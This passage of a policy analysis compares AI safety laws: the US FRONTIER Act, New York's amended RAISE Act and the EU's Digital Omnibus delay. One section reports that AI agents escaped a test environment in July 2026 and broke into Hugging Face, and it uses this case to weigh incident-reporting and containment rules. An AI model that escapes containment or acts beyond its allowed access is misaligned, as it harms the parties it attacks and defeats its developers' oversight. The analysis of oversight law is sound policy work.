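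Trahan's November revision would switch to floor preemption. This would address the criticism from safety groups and make the federal act safer to pass, because states could fill any gap that Congress left. But it would give the industry much less, since a company that sells nationwide would still follow the strictest state's rules and would now have a federal regulator as well. This is probably why Obernolte had not signed on.

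As a middle position, Congress could let states require more than the federal law but make every state accept the federal report as the first notice, in one format and on one deadline. Companies' most plausible complaint is that they must file several different reports on the same event, and this would fix that without stopping a state from requiring stronger safeguards.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

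In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The incident came too late to shape much of the July bill, whose text is dated 22 July, but it gave the sponsors an argument for it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

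If the July bill had been law, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control by 23 July. Moran's seven-day deadline would have fallen on 27 July, and the June draft's fifteen-day deadline on 4 August. Even the shortest deadline would have fallen a week after the victim went public, because the period starts only when the developer has reason to believe that something has happened. Good monitoring by the developer would have helped more than a shorter deadline. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might argue that a failure during its own test doesn't count.

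The Secretary might not have been able to issue an emergency order either. The break-in killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. To issue an order, the Secretary would have had to find that the agents were likely to do something much worse next.

In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, asked for new language on containment, meaning how developers keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, linked the request directly to the incident. The July bill had left a gap by dropping a line from the June draft that required frameworks to cover the risk of an internally used model evading oversight. Trahan's November revision, as Lau and colleagues describe it, would widen incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a developer lets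 AI do most of the work of building its next models, known as recursive self-improvement. The break-in is probably one reason for the wider reporting, though this isn't stated in the published accounts of her revision.

### Why there has been no vote

The House sent the bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Two is far better than the eight that might have claimed the June draft. But the Science Committee approved its parts of that draft over the summer, and they mostly assign work to agencies or fund research. The part that imposes duties on companies went first to Energy and Commerce and stayed there.

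Time was also short. Subramanyam wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. By the middle of that month, according to Saxena, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. That would leave only the weeks between the election and the end of the Congress for two committees and both chambers to act on a bill that would create a new regulator.

Trahan's revision then reopened the question of preemption, which was the hardest one. She had good reason to ask for more, because the Democrats' victories on 3 November will give her party control of both chambers in January, and Obernolte had equally good reason to want the July bargain. The disagreement probably ended the bill's already small chance of passing this year.

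Supporters of a lighter approach could also point to a voluntary alternative. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. These commitments resemble part of the FRONTIER Act, and companies that keep them might improve their safety sooner than a law could make them. But no court can enforce the accord, and it does not bind developers that didn't sign. An executive order in June had already set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Each measure gives hesitant members of Congress a reason to wait and see whether it works.

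Congress can pass a standalone technology bill in a year like this. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a bipartisan permitting bill that also put cost rules on data centres. A permitting law offers builders something they want, which makes the new rules easier to accept. It also addresses a subject voters can see. People notice a data centre near their town and worry about what it will cost them, while few ever see an incident report about a model's weights. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

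### The arithmetic of the next Congress

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A bill with floor preemption could therefore pass the House on Democratic votes alone but would need some Republican agreement to become law.

The new majority has not settled who would handle it. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Moran helps lead the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. It plans to write AI bills and help Congress respond when AI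 systems fail, but a caucus can't approve a bill or clear one for the NDAA.

### Should it go into a must-pass bill?

The best reason to attach the FRONTIER Act to a larger bill is that a contested AI bill could easily fall short of 60 votes in the Senate on its own. If it were included in the FY2028 defence bill, senators would cast a single vote on the whole package, as they did when the Corporate Transparency Act was part of an earlier defence bill.

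The case against is that the bill isn't ready. It gives one official the power to halt a company's main product, and members should be able to debate and amend that. It also contains plain mistakes. Several sections cite lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered paragraphs. A committee would fix this quickly, but negotiators working on a 1,000-page compromise in December might miss it. They could also weaken the incident definition in private, without anyone having to defend the change.

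The need for clearance limits what supporters could attach. The table lists whose agreement each part would probably need, besides that of the leaders managing the larger bill.

| Part | Committees that would probably have to agree | Could it go alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The new office | House Energy and Commerce, House Science, Senate Commerce | Yes; it mainly gives an agency work, though it needs money |
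| Incident reporting | The same three | Yes, with its definitions and penalties |
| Safety frameworks and yearly audits | The same three | Yes, but officials must write minimum rules |
| Licensed verifiers | The same three | Not easily; they need frameworks to assess and an office to license them |
| Emergency orders | The same three, and perhaps Judiciary in both chambers | Yes on paper, but most likely to draw objections |
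| Preemption | House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce | Yes, but without federal duties it would repeat the fight of 2025 |

With three committees involved, the "Four Corners" practice requires six people to agree, three from each party. One would presumably be Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce. He led the effort to pause state AI laws in 2025 and is unlikely to accept a reporting duty that leaves all those laws in force.

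Incident reporting is the best candidate for an early vehicle. Large developers and safety advocates both support more disclosure, according to Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat quoted by Saxena, and a reporting duty doesn't require the government to decide how safe a model must be. The July bill also lists its three preempted subjects separately, so negotiators could pair the reporting duty with preemption on reporting alone and leave state rules on frameworks and audits in place. If Congress passes only another short extension of the 2015 cyber information-sharing law this month, a later renewal could include the reporting duty. The two subjects are closely related, and industry wants the renewal, which the June draft would have extended to 2035.

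The emergency power should wait until a committee has held hearings and voted on it. Attaching the easy part first carries a risk, because members may feel they have dealt with AI safety and lose interest in the rest. But if the government received reports of serious incidents, it would at least have evidence to show them. At present it depends on developers and their victims to volunteer that evidence.

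## New York and the European Union: changing AI duties through a second bill

Unlike Congress, New York and the European Union have each passed a standalone law that places binding duties on AI developers. Both then changed those duties through a second bill before most had taken effect. New York's governor demanded changes in exchange for her signature. The EU's legislators acted because a deadline was close and companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to meet it.

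### A signature in exchange for a second bill

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December.

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the legislature usually holds a bill until the governor asks for it, and her time limit for deciding starts only then. This custom allowed her to wait six months. In 2023 she waited until 22 December to veto a ban on non-compete agreements.

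The wait leaves time to negotiate a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the bill as passed on condition that legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes she wants. No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, and if it refused, the original would stay in force. No legislature has refused, probably because the governor could veto its later bills in return. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any earlier governor, on about one in seven of the bills she receives.

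Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text almost word for word with that of SB 53, California's weaker law on frontier developers, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The talks stalled for a time before legislators won some provisions back. They had reason to settle, since California's governor had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, Kiowa County Press reported.

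The second bill, introduced in January 2026, repealed the whole RAISE text and replaced it with a new one. Hochul had signed it by April.

### The RAISE Act before and after

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it, with its replacement, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended |
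|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations costing over $100 million, or copied from such a model at a cost of over $5 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Developers covered | Those that have spent over $100 million on training such models | All developers of such models; heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety duties | Write and publish a safety protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, release no model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Large developers publish a detailed safety framework and follow it |
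| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the biggest loss. The original also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, so the state could have tried to stop a release before anyone was hurt. The new version requires large developers to explain how they review risks before a release, but it doesn't forbid risky releases. This change plainly weakens the law, as does cutting the fines by 90%.

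The change in coverage is harder to classify because it narrows some duties and widens others. Under the revenue test, as under the FRONTIER Act's tiers, developers that spend heavily but earn little avoid the heavier duties. City & State New York pointed out that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. But the amended law requires every developer of a large enough model to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, whatever the developer has earned or spent. The clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would apparently face no fine. That may be an oversight, but it leaves little means of enforcing the wider duty against smaller developers.

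### The same deadline for fewer incidents

Legislators' main success was to keep the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California. They also kept the rule that a reasonable belief that an incident has happened is enough to start the clock. The changed definition of an incident probably matters more, though press coverage and the sponsors focused on the other two points.

The June 2025 text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The amended law's other two kinds of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer,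 match those in the FRONTIER Act.

A developer that discovers a foreign government has copied its best model therefore has no duty to tell New York until someone is hurt. By then, a 72-hour deadline is not much better than a 15-day one. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of stolen weights even if no one had been hurt.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the effect of the narrower definition and the later start. If Hochul had signed the original bill unchanged on the same day, it would have taken effect on 19 March 2026. OpenAI would then have had to report the break-in within 72 hours if it was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, which seems likely. The amended law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes, because nobody was injured.

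The new office that runs the law could fix some of this. It may write regulations and consider "additional reporting" requirements, so it could ask developers to report stolen weights. A developer might object that the office can't add by regulation what the legislature removed from the definition.

### The argument for matching California

Hochul said in a memorandum that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards clearer expectations for companies operating in several states.

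Hochul had a point about specificity. The original required developers to prevent "unreasonable risk" but gave them little guidance on what that meant. The amended law fixes this by listing ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including outside testing, security for unreleased weights and risks from models that a company uses only internally. But New York could have clarified the prohibition without deleting it, and courts regularly apply reasonableness standards to other products.

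New York kept a different deadline and added duties that California lacks, which weakens the argument for uniformity. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that Illinois will also require independent audits from the start of 2027. A provision that received less attention better addresses duplicate reports, because it lets the office accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as New York's. A developer that follows the federal rule would then comply with the state's, provided it sends New York copies.

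Bores said the outcome showed that California's law, SB 53, was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The amended act is stronger than SB 53 but much weaker than the bill he and Gounardes got through both chambers. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, judged that the changes had "dampened considerably" the act's reach. The likely alternative was a veto, so legislators may still have made a good bargain.

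New York has used the extra time. By late November 2026 the office, called DIGIT, had opened a registration portal and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT sits in the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers fees to cover its costs. Large developers must register by 1 January and must send DIGIT regular summaries of risks from the models they use internally. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, roughly one minute's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

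Hochul may also want more requirements than she accepted in 2025. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), she said in September that the state was considering requiring "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model. The legislature could add that requirement through another bill.

### The EU moves its own deadline

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Many of them concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, grades students or assesses people for credit. The second is AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Providers of both must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet accuracy standards, among other things.

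The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. In the EU, an omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act and the EU's laws on aviation safety and machinery. It postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

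The EU has no annual bill that has to pass, but the August 2026 deadline created similar pressure to legislate, because the high-risk duties would have begun then without a new law. Negotiators failed to agree in late April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The package entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start.

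### Do companies have to report high-risk incidents yet?

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. Commentators disagree about when these duties begin. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the duties that the May agreement would delay. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records that the monitoring requirement began on 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products.

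The database seems closer to the wording, because the Omnibus postpones three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems and the reporting duty is in a different chapter. But one of the postponed sections sets the rules for which systems are high-risk, and the Omnibus doesn't settle how this affects the reporting duty. A company could reasonably argue that it can't owe a report about a high-risk system while no system legally counts as one. Unless a regulator or court rejects that argument, few companies are likely to report under this duty before December 2027.

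The duty may never apply to some systems. The high-risk rules generally exempt a system that was already on the market when they began to apply, until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that if one unit is sold in time, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Because the delay gives companies sixteen more months to launch such products, it reduces the number of systems the rules cover as well as postponing them.

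The EU postponed most of its rules on recruitment software and medical devices but, as National Law Review reported, it kept the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These duties are closer to the RAISE Act's than the postponed rules are. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

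### Other changes in the package

The Omnibus contains many smaller changes, which differ a good deal in their effect.

| Change | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer ensure a sufficient level of it | Dilution | Companies don't have to achieve any particular result |
| Features meant only for convenience or performance have no "safety function" | Mostly repair | A component still counts if its failure would endanger people |
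| AI in machinery comes under the machinery law instead | Delay or dilution | The Commission must write equivalent rules that apply by August 2028; protection falls if it doesn't |
| Providers register fewer details of systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Mild dilution | They must still document their reasons, and regulators can ask to see them |
| Older systems that generate images, sound or text get until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-made | Delay | The extension was only four months |
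| The AI Office supervises more of the systems built on general-purpose models | Strengthening | One regulator can examine a model and the products that the same corporate group builds on it |

Legislators also used the package to ban AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Developers of general image generators can also break the bans if users can predictably and repeatedly get such material from the system and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images after somebody publishes them, whereas the EU bans also apply to the companies that supply the tools.

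### Standards that were not ready

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply, and many countries had not set up authorities to supervise them. Starting on schedule would have raised costs considerably. For example, a medical device maker might have designed its tests around a guess about the standard, then had to repeat the tests when the standard was published.

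This is a good reason for some delay, but an awkward one, because EU institutions and national governments were responsible for much of the preparation that ran late. AI Law Wiki called the agreement the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. The strongest criticism is that legislators weakened protection before trying it. The high-risk duties had never applied, so there was no record of their practical costs or the harm they prevented. The standards argument also doesn't explain changes such as the softer training duty, which needed no technical standard.

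The legislators improved on the Commission's plan in one respect, by setting fixed dates for the duties to start. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and other support, with final dates as a backstop. Fixed dates avoid the problem CIRCIA has had in the United States, where the duty does not take effect until an overdue rule is issued.

Fixed dates help only if legislators keep to them. Under the regulation, the Commission should have the standards and guidance ready in time, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. If the standards and guidance are late again in 2027, companies that have put off preparing can cite this extension as a precedent for another.
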